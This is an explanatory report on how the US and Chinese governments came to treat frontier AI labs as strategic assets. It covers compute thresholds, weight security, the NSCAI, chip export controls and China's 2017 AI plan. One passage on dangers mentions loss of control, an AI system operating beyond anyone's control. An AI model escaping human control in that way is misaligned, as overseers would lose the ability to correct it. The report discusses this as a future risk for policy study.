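# Government awareness of advanced AI and the national-security interest in frontier AI labs before 2025

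## What is a frontier AI lab, and why would a security agency take an interest in one?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A general-purpose model can summarise a report, write a program and translate a letter, whereas most older AI systems did one job each. In 2014 the governments of the United States and China treated AI as one military technology among many. By the end of 2024 they treated a few private companies as strategic assets, and former intelligence and defence officials had begun to take posts at some of these companies. It is harder to establish how well security agencies understood the technology during this period, partly because some of the record is still secret.

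Definitions of a frontier model vary. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, defines it as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks, which are standard tests, or on similar assessments. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, counts a highly capable model if there is good reason to think it could pose severe risks to public safety. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, counts any model that ranked in the top five by training compute, the computing power used to train it, when it came out. The three definitions pick out mostly the same companies, but they conflict when somebody trains a very good model with little compute. An official who wants early warning also can't test a model that does not exist yet, but the chips and electricity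 needed to train it are visible earlier.

### From data to a file

Engineers train a frontier model rather than write its rules by hand. They start with a neural network, a very large mathematical structure of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. The weights are random at first, so the output is nonsense. In pre-training, a language model takes in a stretch of text and predicts what follows. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the real text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the network has learned grammar and a great many facts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips and uses roughly ten billion times the compute of the largest training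 runs of 2010.

Fine-tuning comes next. Developers give the model tasks, often with thousands of contract workers judging the answers, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In September 2024 OpenAI changed the method with o1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored 83%, against 13% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. This improvement requires more compute, both in training and each time someone uses the model.

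Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token of training text, and a token is about three quarters of a word. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which by that rule implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one operation a second, they would need about 150 million years to do that many.

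Training produces a list of numbers, called weights. At two bytes each, a common format, Llama 3.1's weights take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cite an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, along with reported training costs of \$78 million for GPT-4 and nearly \$200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids almost all of that expense, but still needs chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the units connect, which is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

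The file's size helps the defender somewhat, since a security team can watch for a transfer of several terabytes. But the lab cannot keep the file offline, because customers use the model over the internet all day. At least one leading model had already leaked irreversibly by the time RAND published.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a slower way to copy a model, called distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation cannot advance the frontier because the stronger model has to exist first, but it spreads capability, even from models whose weights stay secret.

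### Which companies counted at the end of 2024

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model above 10²⁵ operations, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* records. Within two years at least ten other companies had trained something on that scale. These are the eight that matter most here, each with its largest model from 2023 or 2024 for which Epoch AI gives an estimate:

| Company | Home country | Model | Estimated training operations |
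|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | US and Britain | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Meta | US | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Anthropic | US | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Zhipu | China | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| xAI | US | Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

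The ranking is not very reliable. Several companies publish too little for Epoch to calculate their models' compute directly, so Epoch estimates it from test scores. When Epoch tries this method on models whose compute is known, the estimates are off by a factor of about 2.2 on average, which is enough to reorder the whole table.

Other lists differ on borderline companies. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, was founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Microsoft and Amazon had no model above 10²⁵ operations in Epoch's data, but the criteria on the forum's *Membership* page cover companies that can deploy frontier models at scale as well as those that develop them. The same month, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included IBM, Samsung, Elon Musk's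 xAI and Zhipu, the only Chinese signatory. Read strictly, the definition reproduced in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and it is doubtful that all sixteen companies had one.

A compute threshold is most misleading for Chinese labs. By Epoch's figures, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used a bit more than a third of GPT-4's compute and DeepSeek's V2 about a twentieth, so anyone watching only for very large training runs would have paid DeepSeek little attention. Yet the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence up to early December 2024, lists Tencent's Hunyuan-Large among the world's most powerful language models, along with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

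American officials still used compute when they wanted to set a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, from September 2024, proposed that developers report to the Commerce Department every quarter on their largest models, including their plans for the following six months. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations. That is nearly five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and twice the largest figure in the table above, because the officials were aiming at the next generation of models.

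### A technology the state did not build

Every developer in the table is a company, which is unusual for a technology of this military importance. In the opening of NSM-25, the Biden administration recalled that American national security institutions had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion, but acknowledged that the recent shift in AI "has occurred mostly outside of Government". *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draws the same contrast. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the work on nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of Pentagon-funded research, but private companies have dominated AI since the rise of deep learning.

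The administration had a reason to make this admission, since it used the same memorandum to tell agencies to work with industry, but the figures support it. Egan and colleagues put American private investment in AI at \$109.1 billion in 2024, almost twelve times the Chinese figure. They also report that about three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and that private owners hold almost 94% of the American share.

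The state paid for the development of naval reactors, classified what it wished and decided who got one, but a frontier model's weights belong to the company that built it. That company also employs most of the people who understand the model, and may sell it to the public before any official has examined it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an information gap in which companies often share little about their models, especially before release, and cite both commercial and safety reasons. An agency that wants something from a lab has to buy it, ask for it, or find a law that compels the lab to provide it.

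### Who is who in government

"Security agency" is a loose term, and the bodies that deal with the labs have quite different jobs:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems.
- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, and analyses it for the president.
- The Pentagon is the headquarters of the US armed forces and the usual shorthand for the Department of Defense, of which the NSA is part.
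- The National Security Council is the president's forum for foreign and security policy, and its White House staff coordinate the other agencies.
- The Commerce Department promotes American business and also controls exports; in 2024 it housed the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the labs' main government contact for voluntary safety tests.
- China's State Council is the country's cabinet, which runs the ministries under the premier.
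- The Politburo is the group of about two dozen senior leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, and it ranks above the State Council in practice.

### What a government can want from a lab

One reason a government might take an interest in a frontier lab is to use its models. For example, an analyst might have a week to read ten thousand intercepted messages in four languages. A frontier model could translate and sort them all, with some mistakes, and pick out the few hundred she should read herself. The Biden administration told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to plan computing facilities that could run frontier AI for intelligence analysis. It also expected that one shared general-purpose system might replace many tools that agencies had built for single tasks.

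A government may also want to keep the models, and the knowledge behind them, from its rivals. A rival could get them without theft if, for example, a foreign fund bought a stake in an AI company that came with access to its research. NSM-25 directed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such purchases, to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or "critical technical artifacts", a term that covers model weights.

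A separate aim is to guard against harm, which may come from a criminal, a lone amateur, or the model itself. The clearest example is cyberattack, because a model that finds software flaws for the people who must repair them will also find them for an intruder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Biological weapons are a graver fear, though the evidence is weaker. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, but this does not show that the models would. A third danger is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, existing systems still lacked the capabilities for this in February 2026, so an official who worried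 about it in 2024 was worried about future models.

Much of the security interest in 2024 was in what AI models might later be able to do. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo called it "eminently plausible" that the models would have significant national security importance within two years, and he was less concerned about what they could already do.

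These aims conflict most clearly when a company publishes its model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. An American agency can then run the model on a computer with no outside connection and ask it secret questions without any company seeing them. Universities, small firms and foreign armies gain the same access. RAND observes that once the weights are public, securing particular copies no longer has any value, and the developer can't recall the weights or stop users from removing the safeguards.

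How much harm such a release does depends on what rivals already have, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement on judging open releases by this "marginal" risk. Publishing a model gives little to a rival whose own model is nearly as good, but it lets one that is two years behind close that gap. People who agree on the principles can therefore still disagree about a given release, because they disagree about how advanced China's AI is.

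Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to study a model, so a government that wants the weights kept secret may learn less about the model's dangers. Visa decisions involve a similar conflict between two reasonable concerns. In NSM-25, the Biden administration called it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreigners in AI come and work in the United States, but it also warned that rival states had used insiders and research collaborations to obtain American science.

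To learn whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, government scientists have to set it tasks that resemble the work of building one. The memorandum therefore called for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for a weapons programme.

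## How did the United States come to treat AI as strategically important between 2014 and 2022?

AI entered American strategy in 2014 as part of what Robert Work, the new deputy secretary of defense, called the Third Offset. He wanted new technology to restore the American military advantage. While American forces fought in Afghanistan and Iraq, China and Russia had built long-range weapons and air defences that would make it hard for the United States to bring troops and aircraft to a war in Asia or Europe.

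The name "Third Offset" implied two earlier offsets. In the 1950s the United States had relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's much larger armies, and from the mid-1970s on stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. Gentile, Shurkin et al. (2021) point out in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* that nobody spoke of a "First Offset" at the time, and that Work's team told the history this way partly to win over colleagues.

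Chuck Hagel, the defense secretary, launched the initiative with a memo and a speech on 15 November 2014. AI was not yet central to it. Hagel named no particular technology, and Gentile and colleagues found that Work sometimes cited AI and autonomous vehicles but at other times left the technology open, as long as the armed forces also developed new ways to fight with it. A study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, made him more definite. According to Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset foster innovation*, his first priority became putting AI and autonomy into the "battle network", meaning the sensors, command posts and weapons that pass information to one another.

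In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work explained that software would monitor the sensor feeds and highlight what mattered, machines would pass this information to other machines, and a human operator would follow the flow of information and step in to make decisions. In these plans, AI was a component that would make existing forces faster, and none of this required a general-purpose model.

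As Work told Eliason, he already knew that companies rather than government laboratories were driving AI. He also expected rivals to follow quickly, so he did not think an American lead would last the thirty or forty years he credited to stealth and precision missiles. The Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, with branches on both coasts and in Texas, to find small companies that were uncomfortable working with the military. Gentile and colleagues write that Silicon Valley was not particularly interested in selling to the armed forces in this period.

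The more lasting change was in how officials talked about China. Work and others complained that the Obama White House, which was trying to improve relations with Beijing, would not accept language describing China as a potential adversary. In its 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon adopted Work's view that China and Russia were strategic competitors. Gentile and colleagues count this as the Third Offset's success, and say it is too early to know whether the plan offset any Chinese or Russian weapons. Their verdict deserves some caution because they relied heavily on interviews with the people involved, but they don't claim that Work alone caused the change.

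### An office and an executive order

In June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor, created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to spread AI across the armed forces. The Pentagon already had Project Maven, which applied image recognition to drone video, and officials wanted to do similar work elsewhere. The JAIC's first projects included software to predict when helicopter parts would fail and to map wildfires from the air. The Pentagon merged the JAIC into a larger data and AI office in 2022.

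President Trump extended the effort beyond the military in February 2019 with an executive order that launched the American AI Initiative. He told agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets, give researchers more access to government data and computing power, and protect American AI from strategic competitors. The order provided no new money, so agencies had to pay for the work from their existing funds. The American plan was thin compared with the one China's cabinet had announced in 2017, which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030.

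### The commission

A far more detailed plan came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal year 2019. The *Preface* to NSCAI's final report quotes the commission's mandate to recommend how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies for national security and defence. The act's list of subjects starts with national competitiveness and goes on to research, workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. Congress had therefore already decided that the United States should advance AI, and it asked the commissioners how to do so.

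Members of Congress from both parties nominated twelve of the fifteen commissioners, and cabinet secretaries nominated the other three. The table gives each commissioner's main affiliation during the commission's work.

| Commissioner | Affiliation | Nominated from |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Schmidt Futures; former chief executive of Google | House Armed Services Committee |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defense | Senate Armed Services Committee |
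| Safra Catz | Oracle | House Intelligence Committee |
| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | House Intelligence Committee |
| Mignon Clyburn | MLC Strategies | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Chris Darby | In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the CIA and other agencies | Senate Intelligence Committee |
| Ken Ford | Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
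| José-Marie Griffiths | Dakota State University | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | House Armed Services Committee |
| Andy Jassy | Amazon Web Services | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Gilman Louie | Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Commerce Department |
| William Mark | SRI International, a research institute | Defense Department |
| Jason Matheny | Georgetown University | Senate Intelligence Committee |
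| Katharina McFarland | National Academies' board on army research | Senate Armed Services Committee |
| Andrew Moore | Google Cloud | Defense Department |

The NSCAI included Jassy's employer on its own list of members but left out the employers of Catz, Horvitz, Moore and Darby. Press coverage, such as VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, named the missing technology companies.

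The commissioners called transparency one of their two guiding principles and cited five public meetings and more than 2,500 pages released under freedom of information law. A lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, forced some of this openness. A federal judge ruled in 2019 that the freedom of information law applied to the commission, and in 2020 that the law on open advisory meetings did too.

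### What the commissioners said about China

The central message of the 756-page *Final Report* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) was that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. In *Joint Written Testimony*, submitted to Congress the same month, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) warned that China could surpass the United States within ten years if current trends continued. They saw this as the first threat to American technological predominance since the Second World War.

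NSCAI stated some claims more strongly than its evidence supported. In its *Technology Protection* chapter, the commissioners put the cost of Chinese technology theft at \$300 billion to \$600 billion a year. Their source was a newspaper report that quoted a counterintelligence official, and the figure covered American technology in general, not AI specifically. The chapter's argument about Chinese students was more careful. Between 85% and 90% of those who complete doctorates at American universities stay in the country, and the commissioners argued that the United States gained from them. They wanted stricter visa checks on researchers tied to foreign militaries, but they opposed cutting most of the links between American and Chinese science.

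They were also less hawkish on weapons than their talk of winning might suggest. They rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in American interests. But they recommended that the United States declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

### What they asked for

The commissioners set a 2025 deadline for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready", with shared computing systems and a trained workforce. They thought intelligence would benefit from AI more than any other national security mission. They also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, to be chaired by the vice president (Defense One, 2021).

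These are some of the main sums in NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, which the commissioners offered as initial estimates:

| Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | \$2 billion in fiscal 2022, doubling every year to \$32 billion in 2026 |
| Military AI research | \$8 billion a year |
| National Technology Foundation, a new research funder | \$1 billion in 2022, rising to \$20 billion in 2026 |
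| Grants for chip factories | \$15 billion in total |
| Long-term technology programme for the intelligence agencies | \$1 billion a year |
| New National Defense Education Act | \$8.2 billion, once |
| Digital Service Academy, to train government technologists | \$40 million to start |
| Independent testing of national security AI that could affect people in the US | \$1.2 million a year |

The rows overlap because some of the civilian research money would pass through the new foundation, as Peterson of the American Institute of Physics explained. Schmidt and Work's letter calls for \$40 billion for AI research, which matches the sum of the 2026 civilian and military budgets. It also calls for perhaps \$35 billion for American chipmaking, which is close to the table's \$34 billion total for factory grants, chip research and packaging.

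The commissioners wrote that leaders would not adopt AI systems that failed unpredictably, and they asked for research on making them reliable. But the sum they requested for independent testing centres, shown in the last row of the table, was less than a thousandth of what they wanted for military AI research. They also asked for \$25 million for test facilities at the government's standards institute and \$21.5 million for officials responsible for AI in each security agency, which is still very little compared with the rest.

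### What Congress and the White House adopted

The commissioners began making recommendations before their final report. In NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, from 2020, they explained that they would publish proposals every quarter so that Congress could use them in that year's budget and defence bills. The commissioners reported that Congress had adopted "a number of" their recommendations in the defence act for fiscal 2021. That act also gave the president's AI initiative a basis in law and set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power and data for academic researchers. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot version in January 2024.

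Of the commissioners' recommendations, funding for chip factories had the most success. In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included \$39 billion in manufacturing incentives, well over twice the grants they had requested. But a worldwide chip shortage had already stopped car production lines, and President Biden had promised money for chips, before the final report came out, so the law's resemblance to the recommendation doesn't show how much the commissioners influenced it.

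By the end of 2024, the government had not created the Technology Competitiveness Council or the Digital Service Academy that the commission had proposed. Civilian research funding also had not doubled every year as proposed, and in May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still calling for the \$32 billion that the commission had wanted by 2026.

### Did the companies write their own policy?

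Four of the fifteen commissioners worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle. Schmidt had left Google but still held a large stake in its parent company. These commissioners helped write a report that urged the government to spend far more on AI, buy commercial AI, and build research infrastructure out of cloud computing, which all four companies sell. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose the same four companies to share a cloud contract worth up to \$9 billion. Someone could understandably suspect that the industry members promoted a race with China because they would profit from it.

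The suspicion is hard to reconcile with the timing. Robert Work had argued since 2014 that China was a strategic competitor and that AI would matter in a war with it. The Pentagon had made the first claim official policy before the commission first met. Congress chose the commission's subject, politicians from both parties chose most of its members, and all fifteen agreed on the final report. Not every recommendation served the big companies. Schmidt and Work wrote that they feared only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs, so they wanted shared computing for everyone else.

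That last point could also support the charge, because a government that provides shared cloud computing may well rent it from Amazon or Microsoft. Agreement among fifteen people is also not very reassuring when several of them have similar interests. The charge seems weak as an explanation of why the commissioners feared China, but stronger as an explanation of the remedies they preferred. People who build and sell AI tend to think more AI is the answer to most problems, and they can believe this sincerely. A commission with more outsiders might have reached the same view of China but asked for more than \$1.2 million for independent tests.

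### From a relative lead to the largest possible one

Export controls are the clearest case where the government went further than the commission recommended. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, so they recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan presumptively deny licences to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. They proposed milder controls on AI chips themselves, restricting sales for uses that violated human rights and requiring exporters to file reports.

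Eighteen months later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the idea of a fixed margin. He was speaking on 16 September 2022 at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), in what Boston Global Forum (2022) described as a keynote speech. Schmidt had founded SCSP to continue the commission's work, and its board of advisers included him, Work and Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the NSCAI.

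Sullivan said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* quotes him as saying that for technologies as foundational as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as ...". Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer, called the speech a transformational document in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

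Under a sliding scale, officials block the newest chip but let China buy it once American companies are two generations ahead, so China keeps advancing, a few years behind. If the aim is the largest possible lead, officials keep the limit fixed while American chips improve, and the gap between those chips and the ones China may buy grows every year. Under the old sliding-scale policy, officials also looked more closely at what a buyer would do. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) explains that the United States then blocked a sale if the item was likely to serve a military purpose or if the sale would erode the American edge in technologies with military uses.

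### Why chips?

Building advanced AI takes skilled people, data, algorithms and computing power, and the first three are hard to keep from a rival. Researchers publish algorithms, and much AI software is open source. Companies collect data everywhere, and China has plenty of its own. The commissioners had warned that many of the AI components most important to national security were also common in business, which made controls hard to design. By March 2021 the Commerce Department had not identified any "emerging" or "foundational" technologies to restrict under a law that Congress passed in 2018 for that purpose.

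Advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from China, produced the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. This concentration made the supply fragile but also easy to cut off. According to the legal summary *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, every high-end chip in the world had some direct or indirect connection to the United States, and China had no substitutes of equal quality. American officials could therefore claim authority even over a chip that a Taiwanese factory made for a Chinese customer.

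On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment and technology China would need to make its own. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, had spent much of his 36-year government career at the Pentagon (CNAS, 2022). The rule also stopped American citizens and green card holders from supporting advanced chip production in China without permission, as Ambrose (2022) noted in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*. Some companies had to suspend work there immediately.

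Critics thought the rule would backfire, for reasons that CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* lays out. Chinese chip designers had too few customers to fund products as good as those of Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers, and their weaker products kept customers away. If Washington banned sales of American chips to China, the Chinese designers would gain the customers they lacked.

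This would be a strong objection to a ban on finished chips alone, and it still has some force over a long period, since the ban gives every Chinese AI company a reason to support a domestic supplier. But a chip designer also needs a factory, and the October rule denied Chinese chipmakers American machines and engineers as well. New customers would therefore not be enough to close the gap quickly.

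Another dispute was over whether to wait for allies. The NSCAI had recommended acting together with the Dutch and the Japanese, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines, but the administration acted first and negotiated afterwards. According to CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), spending more time persuading allies would have given China more time to buy what it needed. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023. The delay left a gap in the controls, though probably a smaller one than if Washington had waited for everyone to agree.

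### How a chip slipped under the limit

To decide which chips needed a licence, officials had to measure how advanced each chip was. They multiplied the number of operations a chip can perform each second by the length of each operation in bits. For example, a chip might perform 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 200 trillion 8-bit operations. Its score, in trillions, is 1,600 in both cases, so the manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting the speed for a different kind of arithmetic.

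The limit applied only to chips that had a high score and could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. The speed condition made sense because chips with slow links spend much of a large training run waiting for one another. A powerful chip with a poor link might be better suited to video games than to supercomputing.

Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI models at the time, met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic at the same speed but had a slower link to other chips, so the rule didn't cover it. The slower link hindered Chinese developers less than the officials had hoped, because engineers can often divide up a model so that the chips exchange less data.

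In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link speed condition, which brought the A800 under export controls, and added a test of a chip's computing power relative to its area. In December 2025, however, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is considerably more powerful than the A100.

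## What did China's government decide about AI, and how does it deal with its own labs?

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, about a year before the US Congress created the NSCAI. The main goal was for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. An English version by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), gives two earlier deadlines as well:

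| Deadline | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control security risks |
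| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws and norms |

Core companies make AI that any industry can use, and related companies build it into products such as cars, though *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) notes that the line between them is fuzzy. The 2030 target for the core industry was about \$150 billion. *Beijing's AI Strategy* (Laskai) put the industry's size in 2017 at around 10 billion yuan, so the planners wanted it to grow a hundredfold in thirteen years.

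These figures measure economic output. The planners set no comparable target for how capable the AI should be, and China could in principle reach a trillion yuan by selling face recognition and better factory robots.

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few top researchers. The United States restricted chip sales to China five years later.

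Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, warned against reading the plan as a bid for world domination. He argued in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) that Chinese leaders were mostly thinking about problems at home, such as the rising cost of healthcare in an ageing country. He called the plan "not a moonshot" because the Apollo programme had one clear objective, while this was closer to a wish list, with some items included only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. He still expected the government to spend heavily on it.

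China's government also aimed to use AI for political control. It expected AI to detect changes in the public's thinking and mood early, and considered the technology irreplaceable for keeping society stable.

### The military passages

The shortest of the plan's six groups of tasks deals with cooperation between civilian and military AI. The State Council wanted regular contact between universities, companies, research institutes and the arms industry, with technology moving in both directions between the civilian and military sectors. It wanted AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment", among other uses. Military deduction means war-gaming, in which officers test plans in a simulated conflict.

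This is close to what Robert Work wanted from the Third Offset, since both governments expected AI to help commanders decide faster. The section's brevity slightly understates the plan's attention to national defence, which also comes up in the general goals and the passages on infrastructure. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had three organisations in the office that carried out the plan. But Elsa Kania, another of the translators, doubted that the PLA could easily adapt civilian breakthroughs.

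### Ministries, cities and a "National Team"

The Ministry of Science and Technology ran that office, and fifteen other agencies took part. The ministry was fairly small, and both Laskai and the translators saw the plan partly as its attempt to regain influence over technology policy. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, regard the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, as equally influential because it could quickly give grants to AI companies.

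In November 2017 the science ministry also announced a 27-member advisory committee, made up mostly of senior academics. Five members came from companies, a smaller share than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had on the NSCAI. Four of the five represented the firms the ministry had named its AI "National Team": Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, a voice recognition company. The fifth came from Horizon Robotics, which designed AI chips for cars.

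These companies had invested in AI long before the plan. Triolo and Goodrich conclude that the government was "riding a wave" of private development. According to Ding, the industry ministry called in thirty leading firms to help write the indicators for its three-year AI plan. Official favour in 2017 did not reliably predict which labs would matter later. DeepSeek, which attracted the most foreign attention in 2025, was founded in 2023.

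The leadership uses central plans of this sort to tell lower officials what it wants, and cities then compete to provide it. Shanghai signed an agreement with fifteen AI organisations. A development zone in Wuhan set aside 200 million yuan a year to attract talent and support innovation. Beijing announced an industrial park in an outlying district, but Triolo and Goodrich saw no major resources behind it. They also recalled that earlier national campaigns for the "internet of things" and "big data" had faded. Ding estimates that by early 2018, investment funds set up by local governments and state companies had put more than \$1 billion into Chinese start-ups, with AI and healthcare as the recent priorities.

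### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that people in China have played for thousands of years. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world. China blocked live coverage of his defeat, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), and the State Council published its AI plan two months later.

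Many writers have called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957 and led to the space race. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the strong version of this claim, saying the Chinese learned from the 2016 match that AI would be critical to economic and military power and that they were behind the West.

The best evidence for this comes from two professors who advised on the plan. They used the phrase themselves and, according to Ding, described officials immediately reconsidering China's AI strategy. They were close to the decision, but people who advise on a plan to fund AI research have no reason to play down such an event.

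AlphaGo's defeat of Lee in March 2016 is unlikely to have been the origin of the policy. The State Council had already included AI in a July 2015 plan to bring the internet into more industries. The planning commission and other agencies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, which left very little time for the match to have prompted it. AI was not among the fifteen scientific "megaprojects" the government announced that July, and officials added it only in February 2017. Tianjin, a large port city, announced a \$5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan came out.

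Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor in Beijing, did much to popularise the comparison with Sputnik. In an extract from his book, published on the Asia Society's website, he writes that people in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, saw the victories as both a challenge and an inspiration. In another extract, TVO's *China*, he reports that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the 2016 match, but concedes that the excitement did not quite match the American reaction to Sputnik. He was mainly describing investors and entrepreneurs, so his account is little evidence of what ministers thought.

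AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority and helped AI's supporters in government win arguments they were already having. Ding also found that Chinese planners used American AI strategy as a reference point, which could have had the same effect without AlphaGo.

### From specialised AI to "general" AI

In 2018, Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a lecture on AI to the standing committee of China's national legislature (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). He distinguished specialised AI from general AI, and legislators heard that AlphaGo, which could only play Go, was typical of the technology. Tan reported great progress with specialised AI but said that general AI was "still in its starting phase". He called machines with all-round human-level intelligence the field's "grand ultimate goal", and warned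 that AI research had slumped several times because people had set unrealistic goals. He also cited a report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI had co-written, so these legislators had heard of the company four years before ChatGPT.

The party's Politburo held a study session on AI on 31 October 2018. The South China Morning Post's *Develop and control* noted that this was the first time Xi Jinping, China's leader, had gathered the Politburo to study the technology. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the account by Xinhua, the official news agency. In it, Xi called AI an important strategic means of gaining the initiative in global science and technology and wanted its core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". The account mentions neither general AI nor the armed forces.

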